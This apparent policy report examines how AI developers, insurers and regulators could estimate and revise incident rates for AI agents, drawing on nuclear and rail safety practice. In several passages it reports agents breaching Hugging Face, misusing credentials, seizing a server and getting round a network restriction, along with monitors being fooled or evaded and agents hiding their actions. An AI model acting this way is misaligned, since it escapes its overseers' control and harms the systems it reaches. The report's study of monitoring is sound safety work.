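Below about 17 incidents a month, the rate stops affecting the size of the team, because keeping someone on duty day and night takes about five people however few incidents occur. Early alerts are useful only if someone can act on them. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI tested its new monitoring on a replay of the July events, it raised an alert more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents breached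 Hugging Face.

The team that reads alerts needs an accurate false-alarm rate, but only the order of magnitude of the incident rate. If the monitors wrongly flag one agent-hour in 100,000, they will raise 500 false alarms a month. If they catch 19 incidents in 20, they will also raise about 38 genuine alerts. Doubling the incident rate would therefore add only 7 percent to the alerts the team has to read.

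Monitoring is also expensive. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new system requires about 20 percent more computing. Suppose the four developers would pay $2 million a month for monitors that stop 38 of 40 incidents a month. The monitors would save money if the average incident would have cost more than about $53,000. This break-even cost ranges from $27,000 to $122,000 across the interval for the incident rate. Developers who think an incident costs $500,000 should buy the monitors without waiting for a better estimate of the rate, because $500,000 is above the whole range. Those who think it costs $60,000 need a better estimate, because $60,000 falls within the range.

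### When safeguards fail together

Suppose that the developers have two safeguards against serious damage once an incident has begun. A monitor halts the agent, and a filter blocks destructive commands, such as deleting a database. Each fails in 1 incident in 20. If the failures are independent, both fail in 1 incident in 400, so 0.1 incidents a month get past them, or one every ten months. (The 0.8 must include incidents that the safeguards contained, or the developers would be counting the benefit twice.)

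The two safeguards are unlikely to fail independently. If a tenth of each safeguard's failures are common-cause failures, in which the same weakness defeats both, then both fail for that reason in 0.5 percent of incidents. Each safeguard's remaining failures occur in 4.5 percent of incidents, and they coincide by chance in another 0.2 percent. In total, both safeguards fail in about 0.7 percent of incidents, or about 0.28 incidents a month.

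| Share of failures with a common cause | Both safeguards fail | Uncontained incidents a month | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25% | 0.10 | 10 months |
| 1% | 0.30% | 0.12 | 8.5 months |
| 10% | 0.70% | 0.28 | 3.6 months |
| 50% | 2.6% | 1.0 | 1 month |
| All | 5% | 2.0 | 2 weeks |

Going from no shared failures to a tenth does more harm than doubling the incident rate would. Adding a third safeguard with the same weakness would barely help, because the shared failures alone let through 0.2 incidents a month. It would help more if the developers replaced one of the two existing safeguards with one that works differently.

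Developers and regulators can also measure how often the two safeguards fail from a common cause, but only by testing both on the same violations. Out of 4,000 planted violations, both should miss about 10 if their failures are independent and about 28 if a tenth of the failures have a common cause.

AI developers have particular reason to expect incidents to share causes, because many products depend on a few models. Trout and colleagues estimate that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google hold over 80 percent of the business market. In 2025, OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering and had to reverse the change a week later. A less visible flaw could reach thousands of companies before anybody noticed. If a company runs an agent and its monitor on the same model, a trick that works on the agent may well work on the monitor too.

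Trout and colleagues also list weaknesses that could affect every provider, such as prompts that get around every model's restrictions (universal jailbreaks) and malicious instructions that agents pass to one another. So far, researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss. Most companies that build on these models keep a second provider in reserve, which should limit the damage from an outage. A second provider would help much less if a monitor silently stopped working, since nobody would know to switch.

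After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI adopted several layers of protection so that it would depend less on any one of them. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies mostly on isolation and monitoring during training, then more on the model's alignment as the model gains access to real systems. These layers can share weaknesses. For example, a model that started leaving its intentions out of its written reasoning would be harder to monitor and could also look better behaved in tests. OpenAI measures how easy its models are to monitor, which should help it notice such a change.

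Common causes also affect when incidents happen across companies. Twelve investigators could routinely handle forty incidents spread over a month, but they would be overwhelmed if a bad update to a shared model caused all forty in one afternoon, even though the monthly rate would be the same.

### Limits on deployment

The parties might agree to accept one uncontained incident a year and limit agent-hours accordingly. If the safeguards fail independently, the limit is about 42 million hours a month, a sixth below the planned 50 million. If a tenth of their failures are shared, the limit is about 15 million, 70 percent below the plan.

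If the safeguards are independent, the developers would not have to cut if the true rate were below 0.67 per million. Their estimate of 0.8 is too close to that threshold, and too uncertain, to show whether they need to cut. If the safeguards share a tenth of their failures, the rate would have to be below 0.24 to avoid a cut, which is below the estimate's interval. The developers would then clearly need to cut, but the size of the cut would still depend on the rate, because doubling the rate would halve the limit.

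OpenAI has not set its limits this way. In August 2026 it said it had paused some training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It made these decisions after the July attack and after assessing what its next model, Astra, could do. In September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days after one agent got round a network restriction. A single event can justify a pause while engineers find out why a safeguard failed, but it gives little indication of how much the developer should cut back afterwards. A rate would be more useful for that.

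### Inspections and targets

A regulator that can inspect only one of the four developers needs to rank them. Multiplying the partially pooled rates by each developer's hours gives about 3.1 expected incidents for F in the next period and about 2.5 for D, if their hours stay the same. There is roughly a one in three chance that D really faces more incidents than F, but the two are probably close, so inspecting the wrong one would make little difference.

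Unequal detection could mislead the regulator much more. At the detection rates used earlier (80 percent for F and 20 percent for D), the inspector should visit D, even though D looked safer.

It is harder to tell whether a rate meets a target when the two are close. If the target is 1 incident per million agent-hours and developers observe eight incidents in 10 million, there is about a 73 percent chance that the true rate is below the target (using the Jeffreys prior). To show this with 95 percent confidence, the developers would need about 70 million agent-hours at an observed rate of 0.8 per million, or six weeks of their planned use. More hours would not help if they noticed fewer than 80 percent of incidents, because the true rate would then be above 1 per million.

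*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes the use of two limits, common in many industries, which suits rough estimates better. The UK nuclear regulator treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between two such limits, operators commonly have to reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. If the AI developers set their limits at 0.1 and 10 incidents per million agent-hours, the whole interval from 0.35 to 1.58 would fall between them, and the developers would know to reduce the risk in this way without a more precise estimate. The drawback is that people can argue at length about what counts as grossly more.

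### Insurance prices

Insurers need the incident rate to be more accurate than other users do. Trout and colleagues propose a formula for setting premiums. The insurer multiplies the cost of an incident by its probability per unit of use and the amount of use. It adjusts the result for the system's design, the customer's industry and the chance that many customers claim at once, then divides by one minus the profit margin.

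Suppose a customer runs a million agent-hours a year and an average incident costs $50,000. At 0.8 incidents per million hours, the expected loss is $40,000. The insurer adds 20 percent for simultaneous claims, which makes $48,000, and charges $60,000 to earn a 20 percent profit margin. If the true rate is 1.0, the insurer's expected costs are also $60,000, so an error of 25 percent, which a response team would hardly notice, eliminates the expected profit. Estimating the rate to within 25 percent with 95 percent confidence takes about 60 incidents. Selling more policies would reduce the effect of chance variation in claims, but not the effect of this error, because it is in every premium.

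Insurers normally get their rates from tables of past losses. Trout and colleagues doubt that such tables will work well for agents, because the length of task an agent can complete is doubling roughly every four months and the tables would always describe older systems. They suggest using test results instead:

- To estimate how often a system fails, testers run it on tasks like those it will do for the customer.
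- To estimate how bad a failure could be, testers try to break the system, for example by getting it to leak the most sensitive data it can reach.
- To see whether failures spread, testers deliberately corrupt one agent's output and watch what the other agents do with it.
- To measure use, the insurer gets data on activity from the company that supplies the model, much as motor insurers collect data from vans.

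Testers would repeat much of this testing every few months, and customers with better safeguards would pay lower premiums. Nuclear insurers have varied their premiums by up to about 40 percent based on engineers' reports. Unlike an industry-wide table, tests also distinguish between two customers who use the same model with different safeguards.

This seems a sensible start, but the results are unlikely to be accurate enough for the premium above. OpenAI's forecasts from replayed conversations had a median error of a factor of 1.5, even with real users' messages. Attempts to break a system also show only the worst outcome the testers managed to cause, so the true worst case could be much more expensive. Trout and colleagues point out that nuclear insurers priced accurately in the 1970s with very little data, but those insurers could inspect plants that changed slowly. AI insurers should at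 least record the failure rate their tests predicted for each policy, so they can compare it with later claims.

For now, insurers protect themselves by capping payouts in the tens of millions of dollars and excluding failures of the underlying model. The exclusions are reasonable in principle, but they leave the customer with the losses that common causes make most likely. They are also hard to apply, because without detailed logs nobody may be able to tell whether a false answer came from the model or from how the customer set it up.

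### From small incidents to catastrophes

The developers cannot reliably estimate the rate of catastrophes from the rate of ordinary incidents, because the two often have different causes. None of the 34 deaths in the five-year record of Britain's mainline railway came from a train accident, so nobody could have used them to estimate the risk of a collision. Similarly, most of the 40 monthly incidents might involve agents that misunderstood their permissions. Clearer instructions could halve that number without making it harder for an agent to hide a deliberate attack.

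Incidents per unit of use can fall while losses grow, and Trout and colleagues think this has happened. In 2025 a solar company sued Google, alleging that false statements by Google's AI search feature had cost the company contracts worth tens of millions of dollars. More capable agents may make fewer mistakes but get access to more valuable systems.

Estimating the size of losses is a separate problem. Suppose that every incident costs at least $10,000 and that its chance of costing more than x dollars is (10,000/x)^α, a common model for heavy-tailed losses, in which a few events account for most of the damage. With 480 incidents a year, the developers should expect a loss above $1 billion about once in 660 years if α is 1.1, but about once in 6,600 years if α is 1.3. An estimate of α from one month's 40 losses would have a standard error of about 0.2, which is too large to distinguish these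 cases.

The average loss is nearly as uncertain, at $110,000 for α = 1.1 and $43,000 for α = 1.3. When α = 1.1, almost a third of the average comes from losses above $1 billion, which the developers will probably never see. Averaging the recorded losses, whether to set a premium or to decide on a monitor, will therefore usually give a number that is too low. All this assumes that one curve describes both small and enormous losses, which nobody has established.

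Attackers make past rates even less reliable. If a filter blocks 95 percent of attempts, someone who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64 percent chance of getting through at least once. A real attacker would learn from each failure and could share a method that worked. Trout and colleagues expect insurers will always struggle to price criminal misuse, partly because insurance can encourage crime.

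Small events can still give warning if they are steps towards a large one. Britain's rail regulator, ORR, uses a Precursor Indicator Model to track trends in events that tend to precede catastrophic train accidents. The history of the Hugging Face attack supports doing the same for AI. OpenAI's agents had used other people's credentials in May and taken over an internal server in June, so a count of agents reaching systems they had no permission to use would have risen before July. This is partly hindsight, since nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar events led to nothing.

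Precursors are probably better for detecting a change in risk than for estimating its level. In the earlier example of an escaped agent damaging a hospital, 1 escape attempt in 50 got past the isolation. If that rose to 1 in 10, the estimated risk would be five times higher, whatever it had been before, and the developers could respond before anyone was hurt. They should not be too reassured by a falling count, because the count would also fall if agents became better at hiding their attempts. ORR warns that such indicators reflect past events and do not always predict new problems, so it also considers inspections, near misses, maintenance and safety culture.

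### How developers set thresholds now

Frontier developers mostly base their safety decisions on what a model can do. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of twelve companies, nine of which set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which the company must add safeguards. One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make or obtain weapons, such as biological weapons, and use them.

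OpenAI applied a threshold of this kind in September 2026, without needing an incident rate. It concluded that Astra, given the right tools, could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, this made Astra the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, which requires stronger safeguards.

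Developers can test whether a model has reached a capability threshold before anyone is harmed, which is a great advantage. But harm also depends on who has access to the model and how well prepared its targets are. Koessler and colleagues note that companies have tended to ask whether a capability could cause great harm, without asking how likely that harm is. As a result, companies may unintentionally set stricter thresholds for one danger than for another.

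Koessler and colleagues would start from a risk threshold, which limits the likelihood of a given harm. A company might require, for example, that its model not raise the chance of criminals causing a certain amount of damage by more than a set number of percentage points. It would then work out which capabilities would push the risk past that limit and use those as its capability thresholds. This would commit the company to an acceptable level of risk before it saw the results. However, estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to estimate low. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. A shared estimate would reduce the incentive to estimate low, because no company would calculate its own number alone.

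Later work has found little progress towards such limits. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve companies' policies, and none reached 25 percent on defining how much risk the company would accept. Many used words such as "severe" without giving a way to measure them. The scores come from SaferAI, which judged the policies against a method that some of its staff had helped to develop, so they partly reflect a disagreement about approach. They also cover only the written policies, which may differ from what the companies do.

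Ziosi and colleagues write that companies often leave out the safety margin that the EU's Code of Practice calls for, and that they respond differently to crossing a threshold. Some stop, while others add a set of safeguards. In US aviation, the FAA sets the allowed rate of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to each manufacturer. Ziosi and colleagues also caution that numerical scores can suggest more precision than the evidence supports.

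Stelling and colleagues' method pairs two thresholds. If a measure of danger reaches a set level, a measure of the safeguards must reach a set level too, or the company pauses. A shared incident rate would suit the second threshold well. The EU's Code already allows companies to use risk estimates alongside capabilities, so signatories could try this without changing the law.

For instance, the four developers could agree that once a model reaches the Critical level, its agents may work for customers only while they expect fewer than one uncontained incident a year. On the figures above, with a tenth of failures shared, they would expect 3.4 a year and would have to hold the model back. Reducing the shared part to 1 percent would lower this to 1.4. If they also improved each safeguard so that it failed in 1 incident in 25, they would expect about 0.9 and could go ahead, provided that the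 0.8 they started from was right.

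## Revising the figure

The rate of 0.8 incidents per million agent-hours describes the agents the four developers were running when they collected their records. The developers will soon replace those agents, give the new ones different work and get better at noticing failures. They can revise the rate on fixed dates, or whenever the number of incidents differs enough from what they expected.

Fixed revision dates stop the parties from asking for a revision only when it suits them, but they can leave a wrong rate in use for months. Revisions triggered by incident data happen sooner, but they can bias the planning figure in one direction. At a rate of 0.8 incidents per million agent-hours, four incidents in a million agent-hours would be very surprising. It would take about 5.9 million agent-hours without an incident to be equally surprising. If the parties react only to bad runs, which show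 up sooner, the planning figure will rise over time even if the true rate never changes. It therefore seems best to have triggers in both directions and a scheduled revision every quarter whatever happens.

Idaho National Laboratory combines periodic revision with yearly checks for 16 kinds of event that force US reactors to shut down. Johnson and Schroeder (2017) explain in *Initiating Event Rates at U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* that the laboratory reset its baseline rates after five years. In between, it compares each year's count with a prediction limit, the smallest count with at most a 5 percent chance of being reached if the rate had not changed. For ruptured steam generator tubes, two events in a year reach the limit.

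The limits for common events are less useful. Pressurised-water reactors should have about 36 ordinary upsets a year at the baseline rate, but the limit is 75. The calculation seems to use the spread of rates among individual plants, which matters much less for a national total. Using only the uncertainty in the average rate would give a limit just under 50. With a limit of 75, the laboratory would almost never notice a 50 percent rise in the rate.

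If AI developers checked ten rates every month, they could expect up to six false alarms a year at the 5 percent level and about one at the 1 percent level.

### How many years to keep

Ma and colleagues updated a set of industry averages that was first based mostly on data from 1998–2002. The next two editions extended this range to 1998–2010 and 1998–2015. The 2020 update used data from 2006–2020, so for the first time the analysts dropped old years as well as adding new ones. On this pattern, an edition with data through 2025 would be due about now.

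Using more years of data reduces random error, but the older data may come from plants that have since improved. Suppose the true rate of an event falls by 3 percent a year (the numbers are invented). The table gives the typical error in an estimate of today's rate, combining random variation with the error from including years when the rate was higher.

| Years of data | Event that now happens 4 times a year | Event that now happens once in 10 years |
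|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 147% |
| 10 | 24% | 109% |
| 18 | 35% | 92% |
| 28 | 58% | 94% |

A 10-year window works better than an 18-year one for the common event but worse for the rare one, so the laboratory varies the window by event. Johnson and Schroeder used only 2011–2015 data for ordinary upsets at pressurised-water reactors. They extended the window for some of the rarest events from 23 years to 28, although they accept that rates from the 1980s and early 1990s are probably too high for today's plants.

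They also test whether the rate was steady within each window. They use a computer to scatter the recorded events at random across the years 10,000 times, in proportion to reactor operating time. If the real record is more uneven than nearly all the random ones, the rate probably changed. Developers could run the same test with weeks or months instead of years.

The test can detect little with only two events in 28 years, and analysts may be tempted to adjust the window until the data pass. When stuck-open relief valves showed a possible decline from 1993 to 2015, Johnson and Schroeder moved the start of the window to 1994. This probably did little harm, but with ten sparse categories, chance alone would produce an apparent trend that strong about 30 percent of the time.

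### The Reactor Safety Study

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) once withdrew its support for a risk estimate so clumsily that the method behind it was nearly abandoned too. The NRC's *Reactor Safety Study* (WASH-1400, 1975) estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. No core had melted in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation. By the 3/T bound, that record showed only that the rate was probably below one per 67 reactor-years, so the study's much lower estimate depended on fault trees and event trees.

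The study's summary put the uncertainty in its accident probabilities at about a factor of five either way. It also stated that 100 nuclear plants were about as likely to kill 1,000 people as a meteorite was. The American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* quotes Stephen Hanauer, an official at the agency that began the study, as wondering beforehand, "Do we dare undertake such a study till we really know how?"

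After complaints from Congress, the NRC asked a group led by the physicist Harold Lewis to review the work. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) could not tell whether the estimated rate was too high or too low. The original study ignored operators' ability to improvise during an accident and made many cautious assumptions, which would raise the estimate. It also handled common-cause failures poorly and might have left out some accidents, which would lower it.

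The reviewers were certain, however, that the stated range was too narrow, though they couldn't say by how much. They blamed thin data, poor statistics and the treatment of common causes. The calculations were also so hard to follow that outside experts could not check them properly.

The nuclear industry's defenders disputed some of this. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review* argues that the study's average was most likely 12 times too high and its error bars 13 times too small. This would make reactors safer than the study estimated, but it supports the reviewers' view that the study understated its uncertainty, because a twelvefold error is far outside a range of a factor of five either way. The journal article *WASH-1400* (1981) is more moderate, citing a finding that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily "greatly" so.

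A range that is too narrow also makes the mean too low. If the true uncertainty were a factor of 25 instead of 5 around the same median, the mean of a lognormal distribution would be about four times higher.

The NRC responded in January 1979 with a policy statement, which Stephen Lewis (1979), an NRC lawyer, later sent to a licensing appeal board. The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of overall risk reliable. But it told its staff to keep using the parts of the study that had adequate data, and it supported wider use of the method, as the reviewers had recommended. Harold Lewis, who led the review, said on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors* that the NRC seemed to have accepted all of the group's recommendations.

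Many of the staff apparently took the statement as a rejection of the whole approach. In *The Reactor Safety Study*, Wellock (2011), the NRC's historian, reports that one of them later described its "chilling effect". Wellock thinks risk assessment was dead for the next two months.

In March 1979, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island. The study had identified small leaks and operator errors as important causes of a meltdown, and both contributed to the accident. Six months earlier, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC was paying too little attention to these causes. Official inquiries called for more risk assessment, and by 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections.

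The study had been right about how reactors fail, but the accident made its estimated rate look too low. US reactors had probably accumulated around 400 reactor-years by then, so at a rate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt was about 2 percent. If a partial melt counts, one accident in that time was about 8 times as likely at a rate ten times higher.

### How quickly AI records go out of date

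The NRC study did not multiply its rate by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because later designs would be different. AI developers have the same problem every few months. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and by September it had also released GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra.

Trout and colleagues doubt that records of past losses can keep up with AI agents. They estimate that one cycle of developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 8 months for agents, compared with 10 years for cars and 50 for nuclear plants. If records went out of date in proportion to the length of these cycles, the 15 years of data in the latest nuclear averages would correspond to about ten weeks of data for agents.

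How companies use AI also changes quickly. Business spending on frontier AI grew by over 300 percent in 2025, and Trout and colleagues report that a company's usage typically jumps when it moves AI from a pilot to everyday work. An insured company's risk may therefore be quite different by the time its policy is up for renewal, even if the underlying model is the same.

But the insurers' argument rests mainly on how fast capabilities grow, and incident rates need not change at the same speed. In OpenAI's replay test, nine of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour changed by less than a factor of 1.5 between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. A previous model's record therefore still seems somewhat useful for estimating the next model's rates, at least for chatbots.

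Rapid growth also means that developers lose a smaller share of their data when they discard old records. If agent-hours grew 4.4-fold a year, as the insurers' index of AI use did, about 77 percent of all the agent-hours ever run would fall within the last 12 months, so developers could drop everything older and lose less than a quarter of their exposure. A nuclear analyst who kept only the last of 15 years of data would lose about 93 percent.

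### Four incidents in a million hours

Suppose the four developers switch to a new model, and its agents cause four incidents in their first million hours. At the old rate of 0.8 incidents per million hours, the chance of four or more is about 0.9 percent. The old rate is uncertain because it comes from only eight incidents, and allowing for this raises the chance to about 1.6 percent. Either way, the developers should review the rate without waiting for the end of the quarter.

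A trigger like this will miss many real changes. If the new model's true rate were 2.4 per million, three times the old one, the chance of four or more incidents in the first million hours would be only 22 percent. After 5 million hours, a trigger of ten incidents would have a similar false-alarm rate and would detect a tripling about 76 percent of the time.

Once the review begins, the new rate depends mostly on how much weight the developers give to the old record of 8 incidents in 10 million hours. With a weight of w, the estimate is

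(8w + 4) / (10w + 1)

The last column shows how many investigators the joint response team would need if it still covered 50 million agent-hours a month, all on the new model.

| Weight on old record | Calculation | Rate per million | Investigators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | (8 + 4) / (10 + 1) | 1.1 | 16 |
| A quarter | (2 + 4) / (2.5 + 1) | 1.7 | 26 |
| A tenth | (0.8 + 4) / (1 + 1) | 2.4 | 36 |
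| None | 4 / 1 | 4.0 | 60 |

Full weight treats the new model as if it were the old one, while zero weight bases the whole estimate on four incidents. The developers can choose between these extremes by looking at how much rates have changed from one model to the next. Let σ be the typical size of such a change, measured in natural logarithms, and n the number of old incidents. The old record then has two sources of error as a guide to the new model. Random variation contributes a relative variance of 1/n, and the change of model adds σ². A record of wn incidents from the new model itself would have a relative variance of 1/(wn). Setting the two equal gives

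w = 1 / (1 + nσ²)

If rates typically triple or fall to a third, σ is about 1.1 and the weight is about a tenth. OpenAI's 20 behaviours suggest a σ of roughly 0.6, which gives a weight of about a quarter and a rate of 1.7. Agents may well vary more than chatbots, so the developers should replace 0.6 with their own estimate once they have records from several models. By the same formula, each incident in a longer old record gets less weight, because more hours with an old model can't reduce the uncertainty about the new one.

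The developers should agree on σ before the new model comes out. Otherwise they will be choosing between 16 investigators and 60 when they already know who would have to pay for them.

### Real changes and apparent ones

The new model may not have caused the increase. Suppose the developers used to detect half of their incidents and installed better monitors in the same week as the new model. If the new monitors catch 90 percent, the developers should expect 1.44 recorded incidents per million hours even if the true rate hasn't changed. The chance of four or more is then about 6 percent, which is much less alarming than 0.9 percent.

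They can check this by running the old monitors on the new logs. If the old monitors would have missed two of the four incidents, the comparable count is two, and the chance of seeing at least two at the old rate is 19 percent. Customer complaints are another check, because they don't depend on the monitors. If complaints per million hours stay level while the monitors find twice as many incidents, detection has probably improved.

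When the definition of an incident changes, incidents should be counted again in the same logs under both the old and new definitions. Otherwise readers could mistake a broader definition for a rise in incidents.

Changes in use are harder to rule out. The best check is probably to keep a random tenth of customers on the old model for a month, under the same monitors and definition. If the old model's incident rate rises too, the cause is probably the monitors, the definition or the customers' tasks. If only the new model's rate rises, the new model is more likely to be the cause. A month may produce too few incidents for a clear answer, so developers should also compare more common events, such as blocked attempts to exceed permissions. The test adds risk if the old model is more dangerous, and developers should end it early if that becomes clear.

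### What to write down

Ma and colleagues compare their results with those of the previous edition, which makes it easy to see what moved. Developers should go further and publish a note with each revision that records:

- the old and new rates, with their ranges, the dates of the data and the weight on older records
- how much of the change came from new incidents, and how much from a different definition, detection probability or weight
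- whether the old rate, its range or the method was at fault
- the objections that the keeper received, with its answers
- the decisions that relied on the old rate
- the date of the next review, and the counts that would bring it forward

In the example, the rate rises from 0.8 to 1.7 if the old record gets a quarter of its full weight. With the old record at full weight, the four new incidents would have raised the rate only to 1.1, so they account for 0.3 of the rise. The other 0.6 comes from the decision to trust the old record less. A developer might accept the incidents but dispute the weight, and the note should make that possible.

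The NRC had no list of decisions that relied on its 1975 study, so it had to survey its staff in 1978. According to the memo that Lewis enclosed with the policy statement, the survey found many mentions of the study but only three uses that needed reconsidering. In one, the staff had taken the estimated chance of a core melt as a benchmark for a safety objective. In another, after a consultant raised concerns, the staff had used the study to support their view that backup power supplies were adequate. The survey might have missed some documents, according to the memo.

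## Choosing who keeps the estimate and what developers disclose

The keeper of the estimate has to collect the developers' records, calculate the incident rate and publish notes explaining each revision. It will see information that developers hide from one another, and it will sometimes have to tell a developer that its incident count looks too low.

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) names four qualities that a government body needs if developers are to report safety information to it: good security, technical competence, the authority and staff to act, and independence. The paper proposes that developers share details of incidents and near misses with governments, other developers and outside experts, but share usage statistics only with governments. This protects commercial secrets, but everyone else would have incident counts without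 the usage data needed to calculate rates. An organization outside government that keeps the estimate would therefore need a separate agreement to receive data on agent-hours.

### Five possible keepers

| Keeper | Exposure data | Independence | Confidentiality | Power to check reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator's laboratory | Good if the law requires it | High, though governments change | Good, but developers may fear penalties | High |
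| Industry-owned body | Probably the best | Low | Good, if staff keep members' data apart | Only what members allow |
| Independent assessor | Whatever its contracts provide | Depends on who pays and who can end the contract | Uncertain in a small organisation | High while it has access |
| Insurers' pool | Insured customers only | Fairly high | Good | Moderate, through claims |
| International institution | Whatever governments or companies pass on | Fairly high | Harder with many members | Low |

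US nuclear plants report equipment failures to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and Idaho National Laboratory uses those records to calculate failure rates for the regulator. The plants must also report serious events directly to the regulator, so they would find it hard to leave those events out of the industry's records.

AI has no regulator with comparable knowledge. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*, which summarises a discussion among 36 experts in December 2025, points out that public AI safety institutes have the most technical expertise but no enforcement powers. Companies give them early access to models voluntarily, and might stop if the institutes could punish them. A safety institute could still keep the estimate if a separate regulator enforced the duty to supply data.

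A body owned by the developers, like the one that maintains Britain's rail model, would get exposure data most easily because its members could choose to share it. But they could also stop sharing it, or change the definition of an incident after a quarter with many incidents.

Insurers have better incentives, since they lose money if their estimate is too low and lose customers if it is too high. Trout and colleagues offer the Closed Claims Project as a precedent. It pooled medical malpractice claims and turned them into advice that helped reduce deaths sharply. But claims don't record how many treatments went well, so they are better for finding causes than for estimating rates. AI insurers would have the same problem unless model providers told them how much their customers' agents ran.

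An international institution could combine records of one model's failures from many countries. Most experts at the 2025 discussion wanted common definitions and reporting standards, but some doubted that countries with different tolerances for risk would agree on them. The institution would probably be most useful if it wrote the shared form and national keepers collected the data.

For AI, the best arrangement is probably a safety institute that calculates the rate, a law that requires developers to supply the data, and outside assessors who check samples. Until such a law exists, the most realistic keeper of the estimate is an independent assessor working under contract.

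### METR's pilot with four companies

The closest thing to a trial of this took place in February and March 2026, when the assessor METR examined Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) is about rogue deployments, which are groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the companies' internal agents could plausibly start a small one but could not make it very hard to shut down.

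Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw reasoning. Each also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast the technology was progressing. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could release. METR then wrote a single public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication but had no right to approve it.

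A METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately. A keeper could use exercises like this to check a developer's claims about its detection probability.

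The pilot's other terms would be a problem for a shared rate, because any company could leave silently until it had approved information for publication. Among the invented developers D to G, F's silent exit would have cut the published rate from 0.8 to 0.38 per million, and no outsider would have known why. A keeper should at least publish the name of every company that joined or left.

The companies could also redact or anonymise their information. METR disclosed these changes only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and some supporting details were removed without notice. METR acknowledges that it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions because its work depends on good relations with the companies. It also says that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies and left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend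 and that had little bearing on its main conclusions.

The keeper of the estimate would have to compare developers to calculate partially pooled rates, though it could avoid ranking them publicly. It would also have to challenge a developer whose count looked implausibly low, even if that damaged their relationship.

METR says the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability, and that future assessments need clearer disclosure standards. It tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but a news search found no report from a second round. By then METR was working inside individual companies.

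### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each promised to give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. The terms of such work have varied a good deal:

- From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research each had one researcher inside OpenAI. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, as The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports. OpenAI received 61 pages and the public a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose what OpenAI had redacted, and they had not verified its fixes.
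- For a review published in October, METR saw only Anthropic's internal risk report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but used neither power, according to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.
- In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access that its own risk assessment teams have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto their findings and that METR can publicly question any redactions. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access still need its approval to publish.
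- On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

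The terms have mostly improved, but none of these arrangements would yet support a shared rate. METR's access at Anthropic excludes customer data, so METR could probably check incidents involving Anthropic's own agents but not a sample of incidents at Anthropic's customers. Deep investigations are also slow. METR's study of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research took 11 weeks, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* A quarterly rate would need routine records, with investigations reserved for doubtful records.

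Outside evaluators sometimes disagree with the company. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that an Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

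Readers could not fully check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most informed METR's conclusions about risk. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's acknowledgement of this. A planning figure would be hard to defend to anyone who disagreed with it if steps in the reasoning behind it were missing. The developers should therefore agree in advance which numbers nobody may redact.

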